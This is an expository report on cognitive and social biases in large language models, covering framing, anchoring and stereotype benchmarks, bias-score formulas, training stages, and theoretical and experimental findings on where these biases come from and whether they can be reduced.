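# Cognitive biases in large language models: the harm they can do and whether changes to pretraining could reduce them

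## What a cognitive bias in a language model is and how it is measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People now ask such programs medical, financial and legal questions. If a doctor asks whether a patient should have an operation, the model may recommend surgery when the question gives a 90% survival rate but advise against it when the question gives a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses these two wordings to introduce the problem. In *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, Wang and Redelmeier (2024) gave a lung cancer case to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. It recommended surgery in 75% of its answers when given survival statistics and in 12% when given mortality statistics.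 People lean the same way. In the experiment behind *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, those who saw only mortality figures were less inclined to choose surgery.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated norm of sound judgement. "Systematic" means that the errors lean one way, so asking again and averaging does not remove them. The norm is harder to define. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines bias against computable right answers, such as those that follow from the laws of probability or the rules of logic. The surgery question has no computable right answer, and the norm is only that the advice should not depend on the wording. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) treats that kind of consistency as separate from accuracy, which seems right, since a model can be consistently wrong. *CogBias*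 also relies on consistency in its tests of judgement, where an answer counts as accurate when it matches the one the same model gave without the biasing element. *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) applies the term more widely still, to primacy and recency effects, in which an item's position in the prompt affects the answer. Whether every departure of this kind should count as an error is disputed.

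A social bias is a systematic difference in how a model describes or treats people based on a group they belong to, such as their gender or race. Researchers often study social and cognitive biases together because the lists they take from psychology include both. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) started from a chart of 188 human biases and chose 30, mainly by how often the management literature mentions them. The 30 include stereotyping and in-group favouritism as well as anchoring and loss aversion.

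Reliability and fairness are different norms, though. A model is unreliable, in this sense, if its answers change with features of a question that should make no difference, and unfair if it gives people systematically worse descriptions or decisions because of the group they belong to. If an irrelevant number raises a model's salary estimates for everyone, the model makes a reasoning error but treats nobody worse than anybody else. If a model quotes women lower salaries than men under every wording of the question, no framing test would catch the problem, because its answers are consistent.

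Four cognitive biases recur in the research on models:

- Anchoring is the pull of a number seen beforehand, even an irrelevant one, on an estimate. Someone who has just heard "87%" proposes a larger budget than someone who has heard no number.
- The framing effect is a change of choice when only the wording of the facts changes, as with the survival and mortality rates.
- Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, regardless of whether it follows. "All flowers need water; roses need water; so roses are flowers" sounds fine and is invalid.
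- The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one of higher value, such as $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $45, which is worth $36 on average.

A simple dislike of risk could explain that last choice, so a stricter test divides both probabilities by four. Many people who took the sure $30 then prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30, although the ratio between the two probabilities is the same as before.

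### Matched prompts and the bias score

To call an answer biased, researchers have to know what the model would have answered without the suspected cause. They usually write two versions of a question, a control prompt and a treatment prompt, that differ only in the element expected to cause the bias. Malberg and colleagues built 30,000 such tests by combining their 30 biases with 200 management scenarios and generating five tests for each combination. Itzhak and colleagues reused these tests, as did Huang and colleagues.

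In one of the anchoring tests, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who is setting a budget to promote a new service on social media. The control prompt reads "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" and lists eleven options from 0% to 100%. The treatment prompt has one extra question in front: "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" A number generator supplied the 87, so it carries no information about the budget. A model could still take it as a hint from whoever is asking, which is one source of the dispute about errors. The model answers each version in a separate call, without seeing the other. It first reasons freely, and a second prompt then extracts its chosen option. Models tend to favour options in certain positions, so Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests.

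Write $a_1$ for the control answer and $a_2$ for the treatment answer. The bias score is

$$m = \frac{k\,\big(|a_1-y_1|-|a_2-y_2|\big)}{\max\big(|a_1-y_1|,\;|a_2-y_2|\big)}$$

Here $y_1$ and $y_2$ are reference points on the answer scale, and $k$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, which orients the result so that a positive score means the bias known from humans. Most of the tests use a simpler form without reference points:

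$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1-a_2)}{\max(a_1,a_2)}$$

The score lies between −1 and 1. Zero means no systematic effect, and a negative score means the answers moved opposite to the expected direction.

If a model allocates 50% in the control version and 70% after the anchor of 87, the simple form with $k=-1$ gives $-(50-70)/70$, or about 0.29. If the answers were 10% and 30%, the same shift of twenty points would score 0.67, because the formula divides by the larger answer. The score also depends on the reference points. If both are set at the anchor and $k=+1$, the original answers of 50% and 70% are 37 and 17 points away from it, and the score is $(37-17)/37$, or 0.54. The sign of a score therefore means more than its exact size, and comparing two models on one test is safer than comparing an anchoring score with a framing score.

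An average absolute score, which ignores the direction of a bias, mixes bias with noise. Malberg and colleagues included a dummy model that picks options at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero, as they should, but its average absolute score was 0.54, higher than that of any real model they tested.

Other studies count answers. For belief bias and the certainty effect, Itzhak and colleagues take the share of treatment prompts on which the model picks a target option and subtract the corresponding share of control prompts. A hypothetical model that takes the sure payout in 70 of 100 treatment questions and 40 of 100 control questions scores 0.30. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of answers consistent with a bias.

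Zhang and colleagues let the model answer yes, no or uncertain, and recorded how often its answer changed between a gain wording ("60% chance of a favorable outcome") and the matching loss wording. They counted reversals from yes to no separately, since a change from yes to uncertain is a much milder failure. They also ran identical prompts three times on some of their models, because answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same, and only variation beyond that can be attributed to framing. These studies measure different quantities, so a 30% in one can't be compared directly with a 0.30 in another.

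The matched design can also measure stereotyping. In the test by Malberg and colleagues, both prompts ask the model to estimate a characteristic of a group of people, but only the treatment prompt names the group. The model shows the bias if it chooses an untypical characteristic when the group is unnamed and a stereotypical one when it is named. GPT-4o wrote the stereotypes, and many are mild or neutral, so Malberg and colleagues advise using hand-made benchmarks too.

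### How stereotype benchmarks score a model

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text. The two best-known hand-made benchmarks compare the probabilities of a stereotypical sentence and a near-identical one that goes against the stereotype, so the model doesn't have to make a decision. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy".

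*StereoSet* (2020) has two formats, which Öztürk et al. (2023), in *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?*, describe as a test within a sentence and a test between sentences. In the first, the model fills a blank. In the second, it ranks possible next sentences. Each time there are three candidates: one stereotypical, one anti-stereotypical and one unrelated. The stereotype score $ss$ is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical candidate to the anti-stereotypical one, and 50 means no preference overall. A model that understood nothing and guessed would also score 50, which is the reason for the unrelated candidate. The language modelling score $lms$ is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a meaningful candidate to the meaningless one, and a combined score joins the two:

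$$icat = lms \times \frac{\min(ss,\,100-ss)}{50}$$

A perfect model scores 100, and one that guesses at random scores 50. A model with an $lms$ of 90 and an $ss$ of 60 scores 72.

*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) consists of 1,508 sentence pairs on nine types of social bias, all reflecting stereotypes in the United States. Crowdworkers wrote them, and five others checked each one. One sentence in a pair concerns a historically disadvantaged group and the other an advantaged group, and only the words that identify the group differ. An example in *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) is "John ran into his old football friend" against "Shaniqua ran into her old football friend". Comparing the probabilities of the names themselves would mostly reveal that "John" is common in the training text. The original method therefore scores only the words the two sentences share.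 It hides each shared word $u$ in turn, takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that word in its place, and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{pll}(s)=\sum_{u}\log p(u \mid \text{the rest of } s)$$

The benchmark score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence gets the higher total, and 50% again means no preference.

That method suits older models that fill in blanks, and later researchers have changed it. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) reverses it by scoring the words that differ, because the original totals may have been poorly calibrated. Two papers that report CrowS-Pairs scores may therefore have measured somewhat different things. A score of 50% is also weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because a model would get the same score if it strongly preferred the stereotype in half the pairs and just as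 strongly preferred the reverse in the other half.

These benchmarks are convenient because they work on a model that cannot yet answer questions. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a question-answering test of stereotypes, and found that models saved early in training often failed to give any valid answer, even after seeing five examples. Tests of anchoring and framing have the same problem, which probably helps explain why experiments on pretraining have mostly measured stereotypes.

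### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical order: pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer texts, then instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The data are a very large corpus, much of it web pages, cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The institute's earlier OLMo 2 1B, a small model with about one billion adjustable numbers, went through roughly four trillion tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the objective, called cross-entropy, is to minimise

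$$-\log p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{the text so far})$$

averaged over the corpus. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.25, the loss at that point is 1.39; at 0.5 it is 0.69. The product is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably follow requests. Developers also save copies along the way, called checkpoints, and those who publish them let others see when a behaviour first appears.

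Mid-training normally keeps the pretraining objective but changes the data, with developers using smaller, more carefully selected collections. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), it uses less computing power than pretraining and more than post-training, and its purposes include covering new subject areas and handling longer texts. Recent recipes include records of models using software tools, as in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), where some runs trained on 100 billion tokens.

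The training after that, which turns the model into an assistant, is called post-training. It starts with instruction tuning, which uses requests paired with good answers. Itzhak and colleagues used two collections of such data: Flan, which has more than 1,000 language tasks in a single-question format, and Tulu-2, which has longer conversations. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but in the OLMo 2 runs of *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), only the tokens of the assistant's answer count towards the loss. Preference tuning comes next and uses pairs of answers to the same request, with one marked as better. The method in those runs was direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

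In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers to prompts and is trained to maximise a reward, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. For many assistants, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict human ratings. For OLMo 2, it came from automatic checks on mathematics problems and on instructions with verifiable constraints, minus a small penalty for diverging from the model as it was at the start of this stage.

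## Theory: why learning to predict human text could produce biased judgement

Pretraining rewards a model for one thing, predicting text that people wrote. If people's biases show in what they write, a model that predicts their writing well should reproduce those biases. The loss that pretraining minimises makes this argument exact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write it as

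$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[-\log \hat p(x)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the training text, $x$ is a passage drawn from it, and $\hat p(x)$ is the probability the model gives to that passage. This is the same cross-entropy as before, taken over whole passages instead of single tokens. A standard identity splits it in two:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{1}{p(x)}+\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{\hat p(x)}$$

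The first sum depends only on the text, so no model can change it. The second is never negative and is zero only when $\hat p = p$. The loss is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, whether or not that text is true or well reasoned.

### What a perfect predictor does with a biased corpus

Suppose a corpus contains many discussions of the operation from the last section, half in each wording. In this invented example, 70% of writers choose surgery after the survival wording and 45% after the mortality wording. A perfect predictor would give surgery probabilities of 0.70 and 0.45, which is a framing effect of 25 points. A predictor that ignored the wording would do best by giving the average, 0.575, for both, but its mean loss would be 0.682, compared with 0.650 for the perfect predictor. Training to reduce the loss would therefore push the consistent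 predictor towards the 25-point framing effect.

The gap can also grow when the model answers. If a developer sets the model to always output the more probable choice, it recommends surgery every time after the survival wording and never after the mortality wording.

The writers in this example needn't be irrational. Perhaps doctors quote mortality figures more often when a patient is frail. The wording is then evidence about the patient, and a good predictor learns to use it. But when a user asks about the same patient in two ways, it is an error to let the wording change the answer.

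Real models are not perfect predictors, and Kalai and colleagues note that matching the distribution exactly would take a prohibitive amount of data. They make the weaker claim that pretraining tends to leave a model calibrated, like a weather forecaster whose 70% forecasts of rain come true 70% of the time. If scaling some of the probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training has not reached a minimum, and further training will make that change. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. That fits the theory, but it doesn't show that base models copy framing effects. The predictor that gives surgery a probability of 0.575 under both wordings is also calibrated, since 57.5% of all the writers choose surgery.

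Research on false beliefs gives more direct evidence. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) uses the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that the training text makes likely. It tested models available at the time on 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a misconception. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest replied only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. In another family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. These errors grew as models learned their training text better, whereas errors in multiplication, for example, should shrink.

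Part of that result could come from the way Lin and colleagues chose the questions. They selected 437 of them by discarding questions that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which puts large models at a disadvantage. However, larger models did better on questions with the same form that involved no misconception, so size alone does not explain the result. The result is old, and Kalai and colleagues say that post-training now reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, but it still illustrates an error that better prediction makes worse.

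### Errors that no writer made

The training objective can also distort answers where the corpus contains no human mistake to copy. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that a system shaped mainly by next-word prediction on internet text should do better when the correct output is a common piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. They compared this with the human back, which suffers because the mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs.

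Bayes' rule shows why. Choosing the most probable output for a given input is the same as maximising

$$P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\times P(\text{output})$$

If the first factor leaves only one possible answer, the second makes no difference. But a trained model only estimates the first factor, so several answers usually remain possible, and the more common one has an advantage. McCoy and colleagues suppose only that the model should behave as if it carried out this calculation, not that it actually does so.

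"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was decoding a cipher that shifts each letter thirteen places in the alphabet, which requires no judgement. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When it had to count 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that appears more often in text. This is a bias in the strict sense, because the right answer can be computed and the errors lean in a predictable direction, but it isn't one of the usual biases in psychology textbooks.

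Wording also affected accuracy. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 46% of the time when they were written in digits and 17% when they were written in words with alternating capitals. Learning from sequences of words does not by itself make a model treat two phrasings of the same idea alike.

Those models are long out of date. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested o1, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason in steps. They found that o1 was much more accurate than the earlier models but still did better when the correct answer was more probable. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. They had claimed only that some cases are harder than others for these systems, so the improvement doesn't refute them.

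This argument is less informative about anchoring and framing than the one about imitation. It gives a reason to expect answers to vary with wording, but it doesn't predict the direction. The imitation argument predicts that they will shift in the same direction as people's answers.

### Textbooks, context and later training

The theory predicts that the bias depends on context. A corpus contains text that shows framing effects, but also textbooks that explain them and show how to avoid them. The model learns the probability of a continuation given everything before it, so it can learn both patterns. Suppose the 70% and 45% come from online forums, and that decision-analysis textbooks recommend surgery equally often under both wordings. A perfect predictor then shows a gap of 25 percentage points in a passage that reads like a forum post and no gap in one that reads like a textbook.

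There is some evidence that models distinguish truthful writers from untruthful ones. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, proposed that truthful writers share features of style and content, and that a model can infer from these which kind of writer produced the text it is continuing. They could predict from a model's internal activity, before it answered, whether its answer would be true. Further training on one set of facts also made models more truthful on topics outside that set, which is hard to explain if a model stores each fact separately.

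Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) take a similar view of assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. Pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. According to the plain-language account from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, post-training promotes knowledgeable and helpful responses and suppresses ineffective or harmful ones. If this is right, a biased corpus doesn't by itself determine how the finished assistant will judge.

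An assistant that plays a knowledgeable character will still be biased if the experts in the corpus are also swayed by how a question is worded. Textbooks usually name framing when they discuss it, but a patient's question doesn't come labelled as an example of it. A psychology text that reports how most people answered also gives the model another example of the biased answer.

Researchers disagree about how far later training can change this pattern. McCoy and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that next-word prediction shapes a model more than instruction tuning does, because it lasts much longer. They did not test this, and length is weak evidence if a short phase can select among characters the model has already learned. Experiments that separate the two stages, described later in this report, give more direct evidence.

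### Three proposed causes

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) traces cognitive biases not only to the training text but also to the model's architecture and to human feedback during post-training.

The argument above about text also applies to stereotypes. A model can learn the stereotype that philosophers are men from a corpus that never states it, as long as male names appear near the word "philosopher" more often than female names do. Yahia and colleagues have since measured correlations of this kind.

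Pretraining matches frequencies, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback maximises a reward. Suppose human raters prefer the answer recommending surgery 70% of the time under the survival wording and 45% under the mortality wording. A reward model that learned these preferences would score surgery above the alternative under the survival wording and below it under the mortality wording. An assistant that maximised the score would then always recommend surgery under the first wording and never under the second. The gap would grow from 25 points to 100, although a penalty for moving away from the earlier model would limit the increase. Song and colleagues say that feedback amplifies biases, and this is one way it could. Rewards from automatic checks, such as those on mathematics problems, avoid this source of bias because they don't depend on raters.

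The causes can operate together, but their effects differ. A bias from the pretraining text should already appear in the base model and should change if the text changes. A bias from raters should appear, or grow, only after post-training. A bias from the architecture should favour certain positions in a prompt, whatever the words there mean.

### How position gains influence

The usual architecture is the transformer, a stack of layers that holds a list of numbers for each token and updates it layer by layer. The update step, called attention, takes a weighted average over tokens. Under a rule called causal masking, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens, because the later ones are what the model has to predict. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is

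$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(z_{ij})}{\sum_{k\le i}\exp(z_{ik})}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is a score for how relevant $j$ is to $i$. The weight is never exactly zero, so every earlier token contributes something.

If every token in a three-token prompt gives equal weight to itself and the tokens before it, regardless of meaning, the last position is an equal mixture of all three tokens after one layer. The middle position is by then half first token. The second layer averages these mixtures, so the first token contributes to the last position both directly and through the middle one. The table gives each token's share in the last position, from which the model predicts the next word.

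| | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only, one layer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Attention only, two layers | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Attention only, three layers | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Two layers, half of each token carried over unchanged | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version of the first three rows. In a network made only of attention, and under mild limits on the size of its weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added. The paper also studies positional encodings, which tell the model how far apart tokens are. Some of these counteract the bias towards the first token by lowering the scores of distant tokens, which favours recent text.

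Real models don't collapse onto their first word. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain this by residual connections, which carry each token's existing list forward and add the result of attention to it. They replace the attention matrix $A$ in each layer with

$$R=(1-\lambda)I+\lambda A$$

where $I$ leaves every token as it was and $\lambda$ is the strength of attention in that layer. The last row of the table uses $\lambda = 0.5$. The first and last tokens now count for more than the middle one, a U-shape that fits the finding that models make poor use of information in the middle of long prompts.

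Herasimchyk and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for each layer of real models and compared each position's predicted and measured influence in 30 combinations of model and dataset. The average distance between the two profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory. This is good evidence about influence, even though the theory leaves out training and several parts of the network.

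The theory can help explain why a model favours the first or last option in a list, and it may explain why a model attends to an early anchor. But text can influence an output without causing an error of judgement, and the theory doesn't explain why an estimate should move towards the anchor. It explains even less about the surgery question, where the survival and mortality figures appear in the same place and only the wording differs.

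### Whether the biases should be removed

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) dispute the assumption made so far that these biases are faults. In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, they first object that many biases are useful shortcuts that let people reach satisfactory decisions in countless situations. For example, a physician may present a treatment as hopeful or risky in light of the alternatives, which gives the patient a point of reference for the decision.

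They also deny that removing a bias leaves a neutral judge. For example, a self-driving car that is about to hit three pedestrians could turn and hit one instead. A bias towards inaction would keep it on course. If that bias is removed, someone has to choose another rule for the car to follow, and no available rule is neutral. A shortcut that works in one setting may also fail in another, so we can't decide once for every user whether it is useful.

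The two kinds of bias therefore differ in how they can be corrected. Dentella and colleagues say that balancing a dataset can help with a social bias, but that cognitive biases pervade language and can't be corrected without deciding what the correct pattern is. In the invented corpus, an editor could make the wordings agree at 70%, 45% or any other figure. The difference is real but easy to overstate, because balancing also requires a decision, such as whether half the nurses in the text should be men or the share should match the actual workforce.

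The best reply is that such advice is unreliable. An adviser might recommend surgery to a patient when the outcomes are given as survival rates, but advise against it when the same outcomes are given as mortality rates. One of those answers must be wrong, and we can know that without settling the medical question. Whoever words the question also controls the recommendation, perhaps without knowing it. Song and colleagues class this kind of instability as a failure of robustness, even where performance otherwise looks adequate. The defence of shortcuts doesn't help much here, because the patient gains nothing from advice that depends on a leaflet's wording.

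The reply holds only if the two wordings are factually equivalent. If a doctor's choice of words carries information about the patient, responding to it may be sensible. The reply also answers only part of the objection, because a model that recommended surgery to everyone would be consistent. Consistency rules out changing the recommendation when only the wording changes, but the right recommendation still depends on medical evidence and the patient's wishes.

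Many biases don't involve giving different answers to equivalent questions. A model that always takes the sure payout may simply be cautious, and whether it should be depends on whose money it is. Even the stricter test of the certainty effect compares two pairs of different bets, so the choices are inconsistent only under a particular theory of rational choice. The car that never turns is consistent too. Belief bias can be just as stable, and the objection to it is that the answers are logically wrong. Anchoring is inconsistent when the number is known to be random, but much less clearly so when a user might have meant it as a hint. A social bias can also stay the same under every wording, and the objection then is that it is unfair.

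## Experiments with matched prompts: which biases current models show

Matched prompts can test whether models make the same errors as people, as the imitation argument predicts. In one respect they work better on models than on people. A person who has just answered the survival version of a question remembers it when asked the mortality version, but a model can answer each version without having seen the other. Any difference beyond the usual variation between repeated answers must then come from the wording. This conclusion holds for one model and one question, and whether it extends to a bias in general depends on how many questions are tested and how well they represent that bias.

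### The battery that later studies reuse

Malberg and colleagues gave their 30,000 tests to 20 models from eight developers. All were versions released in 2024, ranging from a Llama model with one billion parameters to GPT-4o. The average score was 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some models, and most went in the same direction as in humans. The two clear exceptions were status-quo bias and the disposition effect. The models tended to prefer whichever option was not the current one. Human investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep those that have fallen, and the models did the opposite.

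Models varied widely around these averages. Anchoring scores ran from −0.05 for WizardLM-2 7B to 0.67 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the test of in-group favouritism, where the model rewards one of two people, one of whom belongs to its group, GPT-4o scored 0.00 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.85. Larger or more capable models were not clearly less biased. The smallest Llama had surprisingly low bias scores, but it also failed to choose any option in 33% of the tests, so those scores probably reflect confusion more than good judgement.

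The tests also vary in quality. The highest average, 0.54, was for information bias, the tendency to seek information that could not change the decision. The test compares the model's answers to two questions: how confident it is in a plan (the control prompt) and whether it needs more information (the treatment prompt). A careful manager could be confident in a plan and still want more information, so a difference between the two answers may not indicate bias.

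The loss aversion test offers a sure gain of $a$ or a coin flip that wins $\lambda a$ or loses $a$. Malberg and colleagues require $\lambda > 2$ and describe the flip as the better bet on average. Its expected value is

$$\tfrac12\lambda a-\tfrac12 a=\frac{(\lambda-1)\,a}{2}$$

which exceeds $a$ only when $\lambda > 3$. At $\lambda = 2.5$ the flip is worth $0.75a$, and a model that takes the sure gain has made no mistake. Malberg and colleagues checked 300 of their tests by hand and found three with flaws, but that check covered how well GPT-4o had filled in the templates. It could not detect a problem in a template itself.

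In a larger survey, Knipper and colleagues worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios covering eight biases, and collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models. Between 17.8% and 57.3% of answers were consistent with a bias, depending on the context. Biases were common but far from universal in both sets of tests.

### Human-like choices and rational beliefs

Economists distinguish preferences (what people want) from beliefs (what they think is true), and models seem to answer questions about the two differently. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic questions to twelve models, 100 times each. Six questions concern preferences, such as attitudes to risk and delay, and ten concern beliefs, such as estimates of probability. The researchers called an answer rational if it followed the laws of probability or expected utility theory, which weights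 the value of each outcome by its probability. They called it human-like if it made the error most people make.

One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both parts, you choose between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first part and gamble in the second.

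The table gives the percentage of human-like answers to some of the questions from the largest model in each family.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference: the two-part question above | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Preference: loss aversion | 0 | 66 | 88 | 0 |
| Preference: avoiding bets with unknown odds | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Preference: impatience about the present but not the future | 0 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
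| Belief: anchoring | 0 | 57 | 0 | 100 |
| Belief: rating two things together as likelier than one of them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief: expecting a run of luck to reverse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to preference questions and more rational answers to belief questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and have since been replaced several times.

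A forecasting task fits the same pattern. Bini and colleagues showed six of the models charts of a series generated by

$$x_t=\mu+\rho\,x_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$$

where $\rho$ says how much of each value carries over into the next and $\varepsilon_t$ is random. People tend to forecast as if $\rho$ were higher than it is, so they expect a high value to be followed by another high one even when the series is pure noise. The three small models made this mistake, while the three large ones used a value close to the true $\rho$ when they forecast one step ahead. At five steps ahead, the large models made it too.

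Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help models answer correctly when a question has a right answer. They did not test either idea. The first is consistent with the argument that a reward based on raters' choices can amplify a bias, but the models they compared differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of feedback.

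They also tried to correct the models. Asking a model to act as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by about 4% on questions about preferences and 3% on questions about beliefs. On three of the preference questions, they added a summary of the main human errors and told the model to avoid them. This lowered the share of rational answers by about 29%. The description of an error may serve partly as an example for the model to imitate, as the theory of imitation would suggest.

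### Leading questions in law, medicine, finance and robotics

The classic problems differ greatly from the questions that professionals ask. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) turns 756 cases from law, medicine, finance and household robotics into 54,756 questions. Practitioners in each field set the right answers. In one legal case, someone wants to sue a national chain whose local shop has closed, and asks whom to name in the claim. The right category is "courts". One version of the question asks whether this is a courts question, and another gives the same facts but asks whether it is a consumer question.

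The wording here suggests an answer, much as a leading question does, so "framing" has a broader meaning than it did with the survival and mortality rates.

Nine open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters answered the text questions. On multiple-choice questions with neutral wording, they were right 55–62% of the time. Accuracy was 70–90% when the wording named the right option and 48–62% when it named a wrong one. Model size made a large difference. When only the question itself named an option, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84% with the right option named and 34% with a wrong one, a gap of 50 points. Llama 3.1 70B scored 67% and 61%, a gap of 6 points. The larger model's lower score when the right option was named makes sense if it relied less on the hint.

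The premise influenced the models' answers much less than the wording of the question did. When Kim and colleagues pointed to misleading evidence but then asked neutrally which option was correct, the models were right 67–85% of the time.

The multiple-choice gap is better evidence that wording influences answers than the yes/no result, in which no model answered every version of even one case correctly. Each case had at least 54 versions, and a model that got each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right in only 6% of cases. The nine models also scored only 52–61% on the yes/no questions, barely above the 50% a model would score by always answering "yes". Many versions contained a confusing negation, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?"

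In the robotics tests, where GPT-4.1 mini planned tasks in a simulated home, the wording had a small effect. The model completed 55% of a task on average when the wording pointed the right way, 52% when it pointed the wrong way, and 56% under the original instruction. All the text models answered without reasoning first, so we can infer little from the results about models that do reason first.

### What extra reasoning changes

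Psychologists often attribute anchoring and framing to fast, intuitive thinking that slower thought can override. If models work the same way, those that reason for longer should be less biased. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested this with 30 items from the battery of Malberg and colleagues, five for each of six biases. The seven models came from four families: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without reasoning, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3. Each reasoning model had a counterpart that answered directly, which for GPT-5.1 was the same model with reasoning switched off.

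Kraishan asked the reasoning models to use at most 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 reasoning tokens and collected ten answers to each prompt, for 12,350 calls in all. The limits did not work as intended. Claude used more tokens as the limit rose, but averaged only 620 at the highest setting. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every setting above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often ignored the limit. Kraishan therefore compared bias with the number of tokens each model actually used.

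More reasoning did not reliably reduce bias in any model. The absolute bias score was 0.031 higher in reasoning models than in their counterparts, with a 95% interval from −0.010 to 0.074, so a small decrease and a moderate increase are both possible. An extra instruction to repeat every number in the prompt before answering lowered the average anchoring score on all five items, but by only 0.015 from a starting score of 0.163, and the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance.

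Other evidence on reasoning is mixed. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), a comparison of 11 models found less anchoring in larger models and reasoning models, and a study of price negotiations also found less in reasoning models. A third study found that stronger GPT models remained anchored even when told to ignore the anchor. Kraishan notes that in the survey by Knipper and colleagues, two reasoning models resisted framing better than other models but did no better on the remaining biases. Most of these studies compare different models, which differ in more than reasoning. The Claude and GPT-5.1 comparisons in Kraishan's experiment avoid that problem, but they cover only a few hundred tokens of reasoning.

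### A framing effect in reverse

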